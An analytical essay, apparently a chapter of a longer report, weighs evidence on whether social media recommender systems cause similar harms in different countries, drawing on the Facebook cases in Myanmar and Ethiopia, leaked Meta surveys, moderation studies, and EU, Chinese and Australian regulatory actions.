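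The military's campaign against the Rohingya began in August 2017, several months before Facebook adopted MSI, so the later leaked research on MSI can't show how ranking worked at the time. Ranking may still have contributed, because the earlier formula also rewarded reactions.

In Ethiopia, the 2020 audit found that Facebook had no hate-speech classifiers for the two most widely spoken local languages. War broke out in the Tigray region that November. A year later, a group of men shot dead Meareg Amare, a Tigrayan chemistry professor, three weeks after accusations against him first appeared on Facebook.

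In the opinion article *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia*, Gathimba (2026) argues that Facebook preferred "soft actions" to removing hateful posts because removals would have hurt its meaningful social interactions (MSI) figures. If so, the ranking objective partly caused the weak safeguards, and a correction that treats the two as separate causes would understate the influence of ranking.

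The professor's son, Abrham Meareg, sued Meta in Kenya in December 2022 with Fisseha Tekle, an Amnesty legal adviser, and the Katiba Institute. They blame the lack of moderators and the algorithm, which they say promoted the posts. Meta argued that it was not registered in Kenya and that its terms of service required such disputes to be heard in American courts. The High Court accepted the case because a centre in Nairobi was reviewing Facebook's content when the claimants filed it. The judges have not ruled on whether ranking or the lack of moderation contributed to the killing, and a hearing set for 12 November 2026 concerned only whether the claimants could add evidence. Rohingya refugees had also sued Meta in the United States and Britain by 2022.

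### Before and after a change in one country

One way to separate the effects of ranking from those of safeguards is to look at a country where the company changed only one of them. Facebook came close to doing this in Myanmar before the 2020 election, when it promoted posts from users' friends and family. Employees found that this reduced viral misinformation. The audience and the language stayed the same, so the result suggests that ranking had been helping misinformation spread.

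It is still weak evidence about the violence of 2017. The employees measured misinformation, not hate speech, and the published account doesn't give the size of the effect. Facebook had been adding other protections in Myanmar since 2018. A former employee said many of the measures developed there never reached other countries, so there are few similar cases to compare.

Comparing two countries helps to exclude changes that would have happened anyway, just as a comparison with Twitter could for the parties' posts on Facebook. Researchers could study the end of Meta's American fact-checking this way, using Britain as the comparison. If false posts' share of views rose by 4 percentage points in the United States and by 1 point in Britain, the estimated effect would be 3 points. But that estimate would also include the effects of Community Notes, which Meta introduced as the fact-checkers left,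 and of its plan, announced at the same time, to recommend more political content.

Facebook says it introduced its Hindi hate-speech classifier two years before its Bengali one, so its records could support a similar test in India. Researchers could measure how much the spread of hateful Bengali posts fell after 2020 and subtract any change in Hindi over the same months. They would have to allow for the Delhi riots of that year, which probably increased hateful posts in Hindi and would make the Bengali classifier look more effective than it was.

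### The same language in several countries

Researchers can also hold the language constant. In *I Searched for a Religious Song in Amharic*, Nigatu and Raji (2024) searched YouTube with 61 Amharic queries from Ethiopia, the United States, Britain, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. They collected 9,313 videos, then opened the sexual ones that broke YouTube's rules and recorded what YouTube recommended next. Harmless searches, including the names of children's programmes, returned such videos.

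This design can distinguish a problem with Amharic from a problem with Ethiopia. If Amharic searches return sexual videos in London as well as Addis Ababa, the user's country is unlikely to be the main cause. To show that Amharic has weaker safeguards than English, the study would also need to run the same searches in English. YouTube reported in 2023 that 89.2% of its moderators worked in English, but that count covered only the EU's official languages, so it doesn't show how many worked in Amharic.

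In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) compared English-speaking Twitter users in four countries. Five months after posting, 15% of hateful tweets from the United States were gone, compared with 19% from India, 10% from Kenya and 8% from Nigeria. The Nigerian figure is only 4 tweets out of 51, so these differences could be due to chance. The results give no clear sign that Twitter protected American users better than Indian users writing in English.

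### Counting posts before removal

The main part of that study comes closest to measuring the content available to a feed before safeguards act on it. Tonneau and colleagues used the same 24 hours of tweets from September 2022 as Falkenberg and colleagues, collected about ten minutes after posting. Native speakers labelled samples in eight languages as hateful or not, and some for sexual content. The researchers then checked which tweets were still available in February 2023.

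In the table, each language's hateful tweets come from a random sample of 30,000. The sexual tweets come from a smaller sample, so the two types can't be compared.

| Language | Hateful, posted | Hateful, not removed | Sexual, posted | Sexual, not removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 58 | 43 | 96 | 67 |
| French | 181 | 145 | 37 | 28 |
| German | 74 | 62 | 73 | 51 |
| Spanish | 97 | 80 | 148 | 118 |
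| Portuguese | 32 | 29 | 128 | 102 |
| Arabic | 76 | 59 | 185 | 76 |
| Turkish | 151 | 116 | 545 | 150 |
| Indonesian | 37 | 28 | 57 | 42 |

Unequal removal explains almost none of the gap in hate speech between French and English tweets. French had 3.1 times as many hateful tweets as English when users posted them and 3.4 times as many five months later. The gap may partly reflect stricter French annotators, although one researcher reviewed every tweet that anyone had labelled hateful.

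The correction matters much more for sexual content. Turkish had 3.7 times as many sexual tweets as Spanish before removal, but only 1.3 times as many afterwards. A researcher who collected tweets in February would have missed most of the difference in what people had posted.

These removals include tweets that users deleted themselves, and many had little to do with hate speech. Twitter suspended 12% of the Arabic accounts that had posted a hateful tweet, but 27% of those that had not. There were also too few hateful tweets to rule out large differences between languages. The removal rate was 26% in English (plausible range 16% to 38%) and 9% in Portuguese (3% to 24%).

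Staffing was a poor measure of how much hate speech was removed. Tonneau and colleagues simulated Twitter's moderators reviewing the most suspicious and popular tweets first. With the staff the company reported in 2023, moderators could noticeably reduce exposure to hate speech in English, French and German, but hardly at all in Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic. Yet Twitter and its users had removed about the same share of hateful tweets in Spanish (18%) as in German (16%).

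Facebook's removal rates also limit how much this safeguard could explain. According to an internal document from July 2019, quoted by Amnesty International, the company acted on about 2% of hate speech. Tonneau and colleagues cite leaked evidence of about 5% in 2021. Suppose the rate was 5%, a quarter of all hate speech was in English and Facebook removed nothing in any other language. It would then have removed 20% of English hate speech, leaving 80 of every 100 posts, while other languages would keep all 100, or 1.25 times as many. At these rates, removal alone could not make one feed several times as hateful as another, unless Facebook mostly removed the posts with the largest audiences.

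Narayanan's simulation suggests that demotion could have a much larger effect. Tonneau and colleagues couldn't observe demotion directly. They found no sign that violent hate speech got less early engagement than similar tweets, but they measured engagement only ten minutes after posting, and a platform could demote a tweet later.

The eight platforms that Trujillo and colleagues studied added 630 million records of moderation decisions to the DSA's public database in the second half of 2025, but outsiders can't link a record to a particular post. To correct a comparison between languages for differences in safeguards, outsiders would still need each platform to report, for each language, how many hostile posts its ranking had selected and how many views those posts lost to demotion or removal.

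## Checking whether users are affected in the same way

Even if two countries' feeds were identical after demotion and removal, users could react to them differently. A friend's wedding photos might cheer users in one country and make users in another feel like failures. The most detailed evidence on these outcomes comes from companies' own surveys, because a company can match people's answers with records of what they saw. Much of this research is about social comparison, the habit of judging oneself against other people. Social comparison can inspire someone to exercise or change jobs, but it often goes along with envy, depression and lower self-esteem.

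### Facebook's survey in 18 countries

In November 2018 Facebook advertised a survey to a random sample of users in 18 countries, including Brazil, Norway, Japan and Vietnam. In *Social Comparison and Facebook* (2020), Burke, Cheng and de Gant matched the answers of 37,729 people with logs of their activity over the previous four weeks. The survey's four main questions covered how often people watched others to decide how to act, compared accomplishments, thought about how they presented themselves, and felt worse after a comparison. Each question had five possible answers, from "never" to "always".

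The average comparison score was 2.4 out of 5, between "rarely" and "sometimes", and 7.5% of users compared themselves often or always. What people saw on Facebook made only a small difference to their scores. The researchers measured differences in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely values vary. When the share of posts with at least 20 likes or other reactions was one standard deviation higher, comparison scores were 0.06 standard deviations higher. Country made a much larger difference. Mexican users scored 0.49 standard deviations below American users. If scores follow a bell curve, about 69% of American users compare themselves more often than the average Mexican user.

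The same team added 39 interviews in India, Mexico and the United States for a second paper, and found that country predicted how often people compared themselves with others more strongly than age, gender and Facebook activity combined. Meta Research's *Facebook at CSCW 2020* (2020) lists Vietnam and India among the countries where people did this most often and Germany and Mexico among those where they did it least, but doesn't give their scores. Earlier studies had often contrasted the United States with Korea or Japan, which captures only a small part of this range.

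The gap between women and men also depended on the country. Women compared themselves with others more often in Western countries such as the United States and Britain, while men did so more often in India. The gap disappeared when all 18 countries were combined, so a single worldwide figure would have hidden both patterns. The Wire (2021), which obtained an internal version of the research from June 2019, reports that comparison fell with age in most countries but rose in India, where some women from conservative families compared themselves with women whose families let them post photos.

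Facebook's researchers suggested that men compare themselves with others more in countries where they make up most of the workforce. Of the 18 countries, India had the lowest share of women in the labour force. The Wire objects that the official figures leave out much of women's informal work. With only 18 countries, many other national differences could fit the pattern equally well.

Ranking may still matter despite the strong country effect, because predictors explain why people differ from one another, and Facebook ranked the feed in all 18 countries. If ranking raised everyone's score by 0.3 points, the differences between people would stay the same and the analysis would miss the effect. "Country" also covers more than culture, since the available posts and the safeguards differ too.

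### Likes, comments and ranking

Engagement ranking could increase comparison by favouring posts with many likes. Burke and colleagues point out that popular people already have an advantage. Someone with 500 friends can appear in five times as many feeds as someone with 100, and has five times as many friends who might like a post. If ranking picks the most-liked posts, users mostly see the greatest successes of their most popular friends.

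Comments raise a similar problem, since the MSI formula that Facebook adopted earlier in 2018 rewarded them. Meta Research's *Understanding social comparison on Facebook* (2020) recommends supporting meaningful interactions so that comparisons hurt less, and notes that the ranking already favours posts that prompt such interactions. Yet people who saw a larger share of posts with 20 or more comments compared themselves more often. The recommendation and this finding are compatible if conversation helps the people who take part but makes others feel left out.

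The survey can't show whether likes and comments caused the comparison. People who care about status may choose popular friends, and so see more popular posts under any ranking.

The role of likes varied by country. The researchers expected that hiding like counts would reduce comparison more in the United States and India than in the Philippines. A woman in Los Angeles told them that people who liked or commented on others' posts were like "an army of supporters against me". But The Wire quotes the internal document as reporting a "low relationship" between seeing likes and comparison in India, which is hard to reconcile with the researchers' expectation unless the link was real but small. Most interviewees in India firmly opposed removing the counts.

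### A different order of countries on Instagram

In March and April 2020 the company surveyed about 100,000 Instagram users in Australia, Brazil, France, Germany, India, Japan, Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. *Research on Instagram and teens*, a summary of the leaked results by the campaign group Fairplay, reports that negative comparison was more common in Western countries, such as the United Kingdom, Australia and the United States, while positive comparison was more common in India and Brazil. Women and teenage girls generally reported more negative comparison, though Euronews notes that Indian men were the only exception in the nine countries.

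A second survey, in February 2021, asked 50,590 people in the same nine countries and Mexico about their appearance. A third of users, and 48% of teenage girls, said they often or always compared their looks with other people's. About 26% often or always saw posts that made them feel worse about their bodies or appearance, and 23% saw posts that made them feel better. Comparison was worse in the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and France.

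Fairplay gives no separate results for Japan or Korea. *Cultural differences in social comparison on Facebook*, an academic study of students in Korea and the United States, provides some evidence on Korea. The two groups did not differ significantly in their tendency to compare themselves with others, but they had different motives for doing so and felt differently afterwards.

India therefore ranks near the top for comparison on Facebook, but below several Western countries for negative comparison on Instagram. The difference in questions could explain much of this reversal, because only one of Facebook's four main questions asked whether people felt worse. For example, people in one country might average 3.5 on the three neutral questions and 1.5 on feeling worse, while people in another average 2.5 on all four. The first country would score 3.0 overall and the second 2.5, even though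 people in the second feel worse more often.

The two apps also have different users and different content. Someone might compare careers on Facebook and bodies on Instagram. Even within Instagram, people who saw more celebrities in the main feed reported more negative comparison, while those who saw more of them in Stories, the temporary posts at the top of the app, reported less. According to NDTV, a Facebook spokesperson said the celebrities named in the research were among the most-seen accounts for people with both high and low levels of negative comparison. A list of the most-viewed accounts would therefore be little help in identifying who felt worse.

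| Survey | Measure | More common in | Less common in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, 18 countries, 2018 | Frequency of social comparison | Vietnam, India | Germany, Mexico |
| Instagram, nine countries, 2020 | Negative comparison | UK, Australia, US | – |
| Instagram, nine countries, 2020 | Positive comparison | India, Brazil | – |
| Instagram, ten countries, 2021 | Comparison of appearance | US, UK, Australia, France | – |
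| Facebook, leaked estimates | Problematic use | India, Philippines (about 25% each) | US (about 10%) |

The last row comes from internal research on people who felt unable to control their use of Facebook and said it harmed their sleep, work, parenting or relationships. The Week's *Facebook negatively impacts sleep, work, relationships for about 1 in 8 users* puts the overall figure at 12.5%.

### Differences created by the survey

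India's rate of problematic use is about two and a half times the American rate, but in *Measurement Strategy for Problematic Use* (2021), Meta advised caution in comparing countries because it had done little to check how people in most of them understood the questions. Weighting the answers by additional factors could also change the estimates, and the definition of problematic use was deliberately broad.

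Meta adds that answers may reflect cultural norms and media coverage, and that people newer to social media may worry more about its effects. Some people, especially in developing countries, regard Facebook as the whole internet, so they may blame it for their time online in general. Meta released these notes while defending itself against the leaks, but the problems they describe are real.

Even a good translation can change the results, because "often" may sound stronger in one language than in another. People in some countries may also be more willing to choose the ends of a scale or to admit to envy. Suppose such habits add 0.5 points to every answer in one country. Men who would have scored 2.6 score 3.1, and women who would have scored 2.4 score 2.9. The country looks worse than it is, but the gap between men and women is still 0.2.

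For this reason, the reversed gender gap in India is stronger evidence of a real difference than India's high average. The gap also appeared on both Facebook and Instagram. It could still reflect who uses the apps, since women whose families restrict their internet use may be missing from the survey.

Contrasting Facebook with everyday life removes some of the same errors, because each person answers both questions in the same language. The Wire reports that social comparison was generally at least as common on Facebook as in everyday life. India ranked near the top for social comparison on Facebook, but it was less common there than in everyday life in India. India's high score may therefore reflect life in India more than anything Facebook added.

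A general habit of giving high answers can't explain the Instagram results either. It would have raised both kinds of comparison in India, but only positive comparison was unusually common there.

### Meta's objections

The best-known finding from the leaked research appeared on a slide titled "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls". Raychoudhury (2021), writing as Meta's head of research, replied in *What Our Research Really Says About Teen Well-Being and Instagram* that the figure covered only girls who already had such issues. Of those girls, 22% said Instagram made the problem better and 45.5% said it made no difference, leaving 32.5% who said it made the problem worse. The correction is fair because the slide's title left out that condition.

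The slide also pooled data from several countries. Digital Wellbeing (2021), which republished the leaked slides, lists Brazil, India, Indonesia, Japan, Turkey and the United States. Fairplay's list leaves out Brazil and adds France and Mexico. If half the girls lived in countries where the rate was 15% and half in countries where it was 50%, the overall rate would still be 32.5%. Neither the slide's title nor Raychoudhury's correction shows whether Instagram affected girls similarly in each country.

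Raychoudhury also objected that some of the research relied on only 40 teenagers. That is true of the British and American focus groups, but the survey behind the "one in three" slide had 22,410 respondents, and the two large comparison surveys had more.

The small numbers are a bigger problem for one comparison between Britain and the United States. Among teenagers who reported suicidal thoughts, 13% of British and 6% of American users said the thoughts had started on Instagram. Fairplay's summary wrongly applies these percentages to all teenagers. Raychoudhury says about 1% of everyone surveyed traced suicidal thoughts to Instagram, which is roughly 26 of 2,605 people across both countries and too few to measure a national difference precisely. For thoughts of self-harm, the American figure was slightly higher, at 9% against 7%.

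Meta mainly objected that the surveys did not measure cause and effect. Facebook's *Instagram Teen Annotated Research Deck 1* says that the method can't support even estimates of the correlation between Instagram and mental health. Digital Wellbeing, written by a psychologist, similarly describes the leaked studies as opinion polls. Both are right about the limits of the method. But Raychoudhury also used the surveys to argue that Instagram helps, because on 11 of 12 issues, more of the girls who had the problem said the app made it better than said it made it worse. That argument has the same flaw, since people's impressions can't establish benefit or harm.

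A benefit for most users doesn't rule out harm to the rest, as a psychologist testified for Tennessee in its case against Meta (Dinzeo, 2026, *Instagram benefits don't erase harms to vulnerable teens, Tennessee expert says*). Likewise, the average effect worldwide could be positive even if users in a few countries were worse off.

Later in the Tennessee trial, a Meta witness said he didn't know whether people with problematic use had a problem with Instagram itself or with their phones in general, MLex (2026) reports. A survey that asks people whether one app is to blame can't answer that question. Researchers have to change something about the app and see how its users respond.

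### Experiments and outside data

When Meta tested hiding like counts on Instagram, negative comparison fell by about 2% on average. This is more direct evidence than the surveys, but according to Euronews users opted in, so those who hid the counts might have differed from those who didn't. The test also left the ranking of posts unchanged.

Court filings later revealed a larger intervention, a 2020 project called Mercury that Meta ran with the survey firm Nielsen. People who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison, according to The Jakarta Post's *Meta shut down internal research into mental health effects of Facebook, Instagram* (2025). This weakens Meta's claim that its evidence of harm consisted only of opinions. But the ranking may not be the cause, because leaving Facebook also removes friends' posts, messages and notifications,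 and people who know they are taking a break may report feeling better because they expect to. The article gives no results by country.

Independent data covers more countries but provides less evidence about ranking. Vuorre and Przybylski (2023) compared Facebook's spread in 72 countries with the well-being of 946,798 people between 2008 and 2019. They found no sign of widespread psychological harm. Where and when more people used Facebook, well-being tended to be slightly better, although the results for individual countries were mixed. National averages could hide harm to a small group, and many other things changed over the same years.

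The World Happiness Report (2026) found that among 15-year-olds in 47 countries, the heaviest social media users were less satisfied with their lives than light users. For seven kinds of internet activity, including social media, the link between very heavy use and low satisfaction was especially strong for girls and in the United Kingdom and Ireland. Young people in North America and Western Europe have become much less happy over 15 years. Elsewhere, young people's happiness has not fallen relative to adults', although social media is just as common.

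That contrast is evidence against the idea that the same amount of use does the same damage everywhere. It doesn't show that Western ranking systems are worse, because unhappy teenagers may spend more time online, and teenagers in different countries may use different apps. In Latin America, according to the World Happiness Report, the link between use and well-being was more negative for platforms with algorithmic feeds. This is consistent with ranking contributing to the harm, but those platforms also differ in their content and in who chooses to use them.

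### One signal, different costs

The cost of a ranking signal depends on how much it changes the feed and on how that change affects people:

cost to users = extra exposure × effect of each unit of exposure

Suppose a formula that rewards likes raises the share of heavily liked posts from 20% to 30% in two countries. This raises the average social comparison score by 0.06 points in the first country and 0.01 in the second. The same change in the feed therefore has six times the effect on users in the first country, but the company would not see this difference if it only counted likes.

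People can also press the same button for different reasons. In Mexico, people told Facebook's researchers that they wanted others to be happy even if they felt worse themselves. In Delhi, a 37-year-old woman said people posted "with the intention of hurting others". The people in Mexico might like a friend's holiday photo out of pleasure and the woman in Delhi might like it out of politeness, but the recommender would learn the same thing from both likes. People also may not regret seeing a post that makes them feel worse. Across the 18 countries, only 45% of people who remembered a recent post like this wished they hadn't seen it, and 31% felt very or extremely happy for the person who shared it.

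A fix can also help in one country and harm in another. The researchers considered encouraging people to share more of their difficulties, since users who saw more negative emotion compared themselves with others less. Some Americans were open to the idea, but people in Mexico said they came to Facebook for motivation and did not want posts that brought them down.

To measure the effect on users in each country, a company could have its recommender put less weight on likes for a randomly chosen group, then ask those users and everyone else the same questions. Comparing the two groups within each country would largely remove the effects of translation and answering habits. Meta could start with its test of hidden like counts. If it recorded users' countries, it could check whether the effect, which averaged 2%, was larger in the United States than in Japan or Brazil.

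## Weighing the findings of regulators in different legal systems

Regulators can demand evidence that companies rarely give to outside researchers. The European Commission, which enforces the Digital Services Act (DSA) against the largest platforms, can obtain internal data, documents and answers to written questions. It could ask Meta, for instance, for the country-by-country results missing from the leaked research.

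Regulators publish little of what they collect, and they use it to decide whether a company broke the law, not whether its feed drifts. Article 34 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to assess the risks their services create, and Article 35 requires reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks. A platform could breach Article 34 with a careless assessment even if its feed harmed nobody.

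### What a preliminary finding is

Before deciding a case, the Commission issues a preliminary finding that sets out what it believes the company did wrong. The company can read the Commission's file and reply in writing, and the Commission consults a board of national regulators. If the Commission confirms its view, it can fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *EU-Kommission hält TikTok-Feed für schädlich* ("EU Commission considers TikTok feed harmful"), notes that these cases have no fixed deadlines and that the Commission says it would rather fix the problem than impose a fine. TikTok ended an earlier case, about advertising transparency, by making binding commitments.

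In Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026), Julian Morgan points out that the Commission took about 17 months to get from preliminary findings to a final decision against X. At that pace, it would decide the three cases described below between July 2027 and April 2028.

Morgan also doubts that the findings would survive in court. The DSA doesn't mention infinite scroll, autoplay or engagement optimisation, so companies can argue that they could not have foreseen what the Commission would demand. The Commission could have published guidelines first, as it did for the protection of minors. Morgan sees the findings mainly as an opening move in a negotiation. If that negotiation ends in a settlement, the factual claims may never be tested. A court could also overturn a decision because the law is too vague, without deciding whether the Commission had described the feed correctly.

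### Compulsive use of TikTok, Facebook and Instagram

The first of the three cases concerns features that keep people scrolling. In February, the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) reported that TikTok had not properly assessed the harm that infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and its highly personalised recommender could do. In the Commission's preliminary view, the company also disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it, and its time limits were too easy to dismiss. The Commission wants TikTok to disable infinite scroll over time, introduce effective breaks and adapt the recommender. TikTok told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, that the findings were "categorically false and entirely meritless".

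In July the European Commission made much the same complaint about Meta, adding in *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026) that the company had ignored evidence on how optimising formats such as Reels and Stories could lead to excessive use. The Commission wants Meta to switch off autoplay and infinite scroll by default and make its recommender "less engagement-oriented". Meta rejected the accusations, according to *EU threatens Meta with hefty fine over 'addictive design'* (Taha, 2026). Both cases were still open in November 2026.

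The Commission found what seems to be the same fault in two companies' separately built systems, but the second finding adds less evidence of convergence than an independent one would. The Commission made both findings under the same two articles and was looking for the same defect in both companies. In its announcements, it describes the evidence in almost identical words (risk reports, internal data, published research and interviews with experts) and warns both times that the apps put the brain in "autopilot mode".

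Neither announcement separates the effect of ranking from the effects of other features. An app with infinite scroll and autoplay might keep people up at night even if it showed them random videos. In Kalra's Indian experiment, people who got a random feed still viewed about 86% as many posts as those with the personalised one. The announcements also give no results for individual countries, so they don't show whether Polish and Portuguese teenagers use the apps in the same way.

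### The rabbit holes in TikTok's feed

The third case is much more directly about ranking. On 6 November 2026 the Commission found, again preliminarily, that TikTok had failed to deal with "rabbit holes", long runs of similar videos that users find hard to escape. According to the Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, the more a user interacts with a type of content, the more of it the feed recommends. The Commission considers this harmful when the videos are about subjects such as sadness, isolation or body image.

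*EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026) gives the fullest account of the evidence. Investigators obtained internal documents and data, and analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design. They chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules, including "what I eat in a day" clips. Officials said such videos can seem harmless one at a time but do damage through repetition. The tests didn't require access to the exact algorithm, and the Commission keeps its methods secret so that platforms can't prepare for them.

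That secrecy is understandable, but it means outsiders can't judge the tests as they can Amnesty's. The Commission hasn't said how long its accounts lingered on each video or whether any control accounts watched harmless subjects. It hasn't published results by country either. If investigators had spread the 20,000 videos evenly over the 27 member states, they would have about 740 per country, which at best would be just enough to tell a 10% rate of harmful recommendations from a 15% one.

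The Commission also found TikTok's remedies ineffective, since refreshing the feed helps only briefly and tapping "not interested" stops working after a while. According to The Brussels Times' *EU flags TikTok’s algorithm for amplifying mental health and body image risks* (2026), the system prioritises viewing time over a user's choice to see less of something. Suppose one tap lowers the score for sad videos by 10 points and every 10 seconds spent watching them raises it by 1. A user who taps once and then watches five more sad videos for 20 seconds each has unintentionally cancelled the tap.

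*Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) examines TikTok's 2025 risk assessment report, in which the company calls rabbit holes "Concentrated Content" and acknowledges that repeated viewing may harm people even when every video follows the rules. TikTok rates the risk as medium-high before safeguards and medium after them. But the same rating also covers extended use, social comparison and dangerous challenges, so readers can't tell how serious TikTok thinks rabbit holes are.

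The main safeguard is "dispersion", which is meant to avoid recommending a series of similar videos. TikTok doesn't say how much repetition it allows. To support the lower rating, it cites the removal of videos that broke its rules on self-harm and dangerous challenges, but Isola objects that dispersion deals with videos that don't break the rules. If 40 of 100 videos in a feed are about sadness and two of those break the rules, removing the two would look like a success but would only lower the share of videos about sadness from 40% to about 39%.

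TikTok may have better evidence. Martin describes an internal review, reported by Bloomberg, which found that TikTok had kept about 10% of its users as a control group that did not receive changes meant to prevent repeated exposure. The group included a 16-year-old American who died by suicide in 2022, and US senators have demanded an explanation. If TikTok chose the group at random in every country, it could measure how much the changes reduced repetition in each. A regulator with access to the company's data could ask for that comparison.

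The Commission wants TikTok to stop using viewing time as a signal, rely more on what users say they want, improve its controls and test the algorithm regularly. Removing viewing time would leave likes and comments, which are proxies too. Facebook's experience with comments suggests that one kind of drift could replace another. Relying on what users say they want also has limits, since a teenager with an eating disorder may ask for diet videos.

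TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' For You feed* (2026). The case is still preliminary, and a separate investigation into rabbit holes on Facebook and Instagram has not yet produced findings.

If the Commission is right, TikTok's feed shows people more of whatever holds their attention. That supports the view that recommenders use the same signals across countries. It is much weaker evidence that they promote the same content, because the Commission chose the subjects it tested. The same mechanism could fill one person's feed with diet videos and another's with football.

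### China's rules and its campaign against information cocoons

China regulated recommendation algorithms before the EU brought its cases. Its central government's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022) took effect on 1 March that year. Article 8 forbids algorithms that violate laws or ethics, for example by leading users to addiction or excessive spending, and Article 18 forbids companies from leading minors into online addiction. Article 12 encourages companies to give some content less weight and to scatter recommendations, which resembles TikTok's dispersion. Companies must also let users switch off personalisation and delete the tags that describe their interests. Services that can influence public opinion must file a self-assessment of their algorithm with the authorities.

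Other articles have no counterpart in the European cases. They require companies to uphold "mainstream value orientations", spread "positive energy" and display suitable information on front pages and lists of popular searches, and they bar companies from distributing news from organisations outside a range set by the state.

The rules name no company and present no evidence, so they show what the government wants to prevent, not what feeds did. A campaign from November 2024 to February 2025 came closer to enforcement. *Douyin, Xiaohongshu, Other Platforms Tweak Algorithms* (Dou, 2025) says the campaign targeted "information cocoons", narrow streams of content that match what a person already likes. By May 2025, Douyin had added a tool for reviewing recently viewed content and adjusting preferences. Xiaohongshu, a social shopping platform, had a similar tool and an "Explore More" button.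 The regulator said Weibo, WeChat, Kuaishou and Bilibili had also made changes.

An official at the regulator said publicly that some of the new features were ineffective, that recommended content was often poor and that feeds still fell short of expectations. The official promised regular inspections. Dou reports no measurements of how narrow the feeds were before or after the changes.

The platforms' cooperation doesn't prove the complaint was correct. Douyin's vice president had denied that its algorithms contribute to filter bubbles, but a Chinese company has much less freedom to fight its regulator in public than TikTok does in Brussels. Adding a button also costs far less than changing the ranking. The rules set fines of only 10,000 to 100,000 yuan for many offences, although the authorities can also order a service to suspend updates.

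European officials told journalists that the November 2026 case was, to their knowledge, the world's first enforcement action of its kind. China had been pressing its platforms over a similar problem two years earlier, but through a broad campaign rather than a published case against one company.

### Australia, the United States and Kenya

Australia's online safety regulator covers more kinds of harm than the Commission or the Chinese campaign, but makes no finding against any company. The eSafety Commissioner's *Recommender Systems* (May 2026) argues that social media platforms "overwhelmingly prioritise engagement" and wrongly assume that people want more of whatever they engage with. The risks it lists include compulsive use, rabbit holes, content unsuitable for children and the spread of extremist material. It recommends designing systems for safety from the start and points to a legal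 duty of care that the Australian government has promised. Because it is a position paper, no company had to reply to it.

Much of the evidence in the Australian eSafety Commissioner's paper comes from abroad. The Commissioner cites the experiment by Milli and colleagues on American Twitter users to support the claim that engagement fits poorly with what users want. The claim that boys receive misogynistic videos without looking for them rests on a test of YouTube Shorts and TikTok published by an anti-bullying centre in Dublin. The paper therefore can't count as separate evidence that Australian feeds fail in the same way. The regulator's own research found that many young men are critical of such videos and uncomfortable with them.

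The eSafety Commissioner also argues that recommenders draw on existing social prejudices and inequalities. If so, the same formula should amplify different content in countries with different conflicts, as the table for markets A and B illustrated.

A US jury in Los Angeles reached a verdict against Meta and YouTube on 25 March 2026, in a case brought by a 20-year-old woman who had used social media compulsively since she was a small child. The jurors found that the companies were negligent in designing or operating their platforms, and that this negligence was a substantial factor in harming her, according to The Independent's *Meta and YouTube found liable on all counts in landmark trial* (2026). They awarded her $6 million, half of it in punitive damages, and held Meta responsible for 70%, Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026) reports. A Google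 spokesperson said the case misunderstood YouTube, "which is a responsibly built streaming platform, not a social media site", Good Morning America reported.

The verdict is more final than the Commission's findings in that jurors heard both sides before deciding, though the companies can appeal. But it concerns one person, and the Salt Lake Tribune's *Meta and YouTube found negligent in landmark social media addiction case* (2026) attributes the harm to addictive design features in general, so the verdict doesn't establish that ranking caused it. Huamani and Ortutay (2026), in *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable*, write that the verdict could influence thousands of similar lawsuits. The day before the verdict, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million under consumer protection laws. Morgan writes that American courts have found TikTok liable for addictive design too, but the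 Los Angeles verdict was against only Meta and YouTube.

Kenya's High Court is hearing a very different complaint, over the killing of Meareg Amare, and has not yet ruled on whether Facebook's ranking contributed to his death.

### Comparing the complaints

The table shows what each authority or claimant complained about. A dash means the complaint didn't mention the problem, not that the authority looked for it and found nothing.

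| Proceeding or document | Compulsive use | Narrowing of content | Harm to minors | Political distortion | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU on TikTok, February 2026 | Main complaint | – | Use at night | – | Preliminary |
| EU on Facebook and Instagram, July 2026 | Main complaint | Separate investigation | Use at night | – | Preliminary |
| EU on TikTok, November 2026 | – | Main complaint | Mental health, body image | – | Preliminary |
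| China, 2022 rules | Forbidden | Scattering encouraged | Addiction and harmful content forbidden | "Mainstream" values required | In force |
| China, 2024–25 campaign | – | Main complaint | – | – | Features changed, inspections promised |
| eSafety Commissioner, May 2026 | Listed as a risk | Listed as a risk | Listed as a risk | Radicalisation, damage to social cohesion | Position paper |
| Los Angeles jury, March 2026 | Main complaint | – | Plaintiff used the apps as a child | – | Verdict |
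| Kenya's High Court, case brought in 2022 | – | – | – | Promotion of ethnic hatred | No ruling on ranking |

Harm to minors appears in most rows, but it covers several different problems. A teenager who watches cooking videos until three in the morning has a different problem from one who spends 20 minutes a day on videos about self-harm. In July 2026 the Commission raised another problem, objecting that TikTok could recommend videos made by 16- and 17-year-olds to any other user, and asked it to stop recommending minors' videos through the For You feed (European Commission). That risk comes from who can see the videos, and would exist even if recommendations weren't based on users' interests.

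The authorities agree least about politics. The three EU findings don't mention it, although European fact-checkers have found many false posts on TikTok and Facebook. China's rules forbid companies to use algorithms to influence public opinion, yet require them to promote officially approved values. In Kenya, the complaint is that the feed helped direct violence at a minority.

### How independent the authorities are

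EU and Chinese regulators disagree about what people should be free to read, but both object to feeds that keep showing users more of the same, and both find that the controls offered to users don't work well. This agreement is the best official evidence for convergence. Hostility to foreign technology can't explain both sets of findings, because China's campaign was aimed at Chinese companies, while the EU's cases concern foreign ones.

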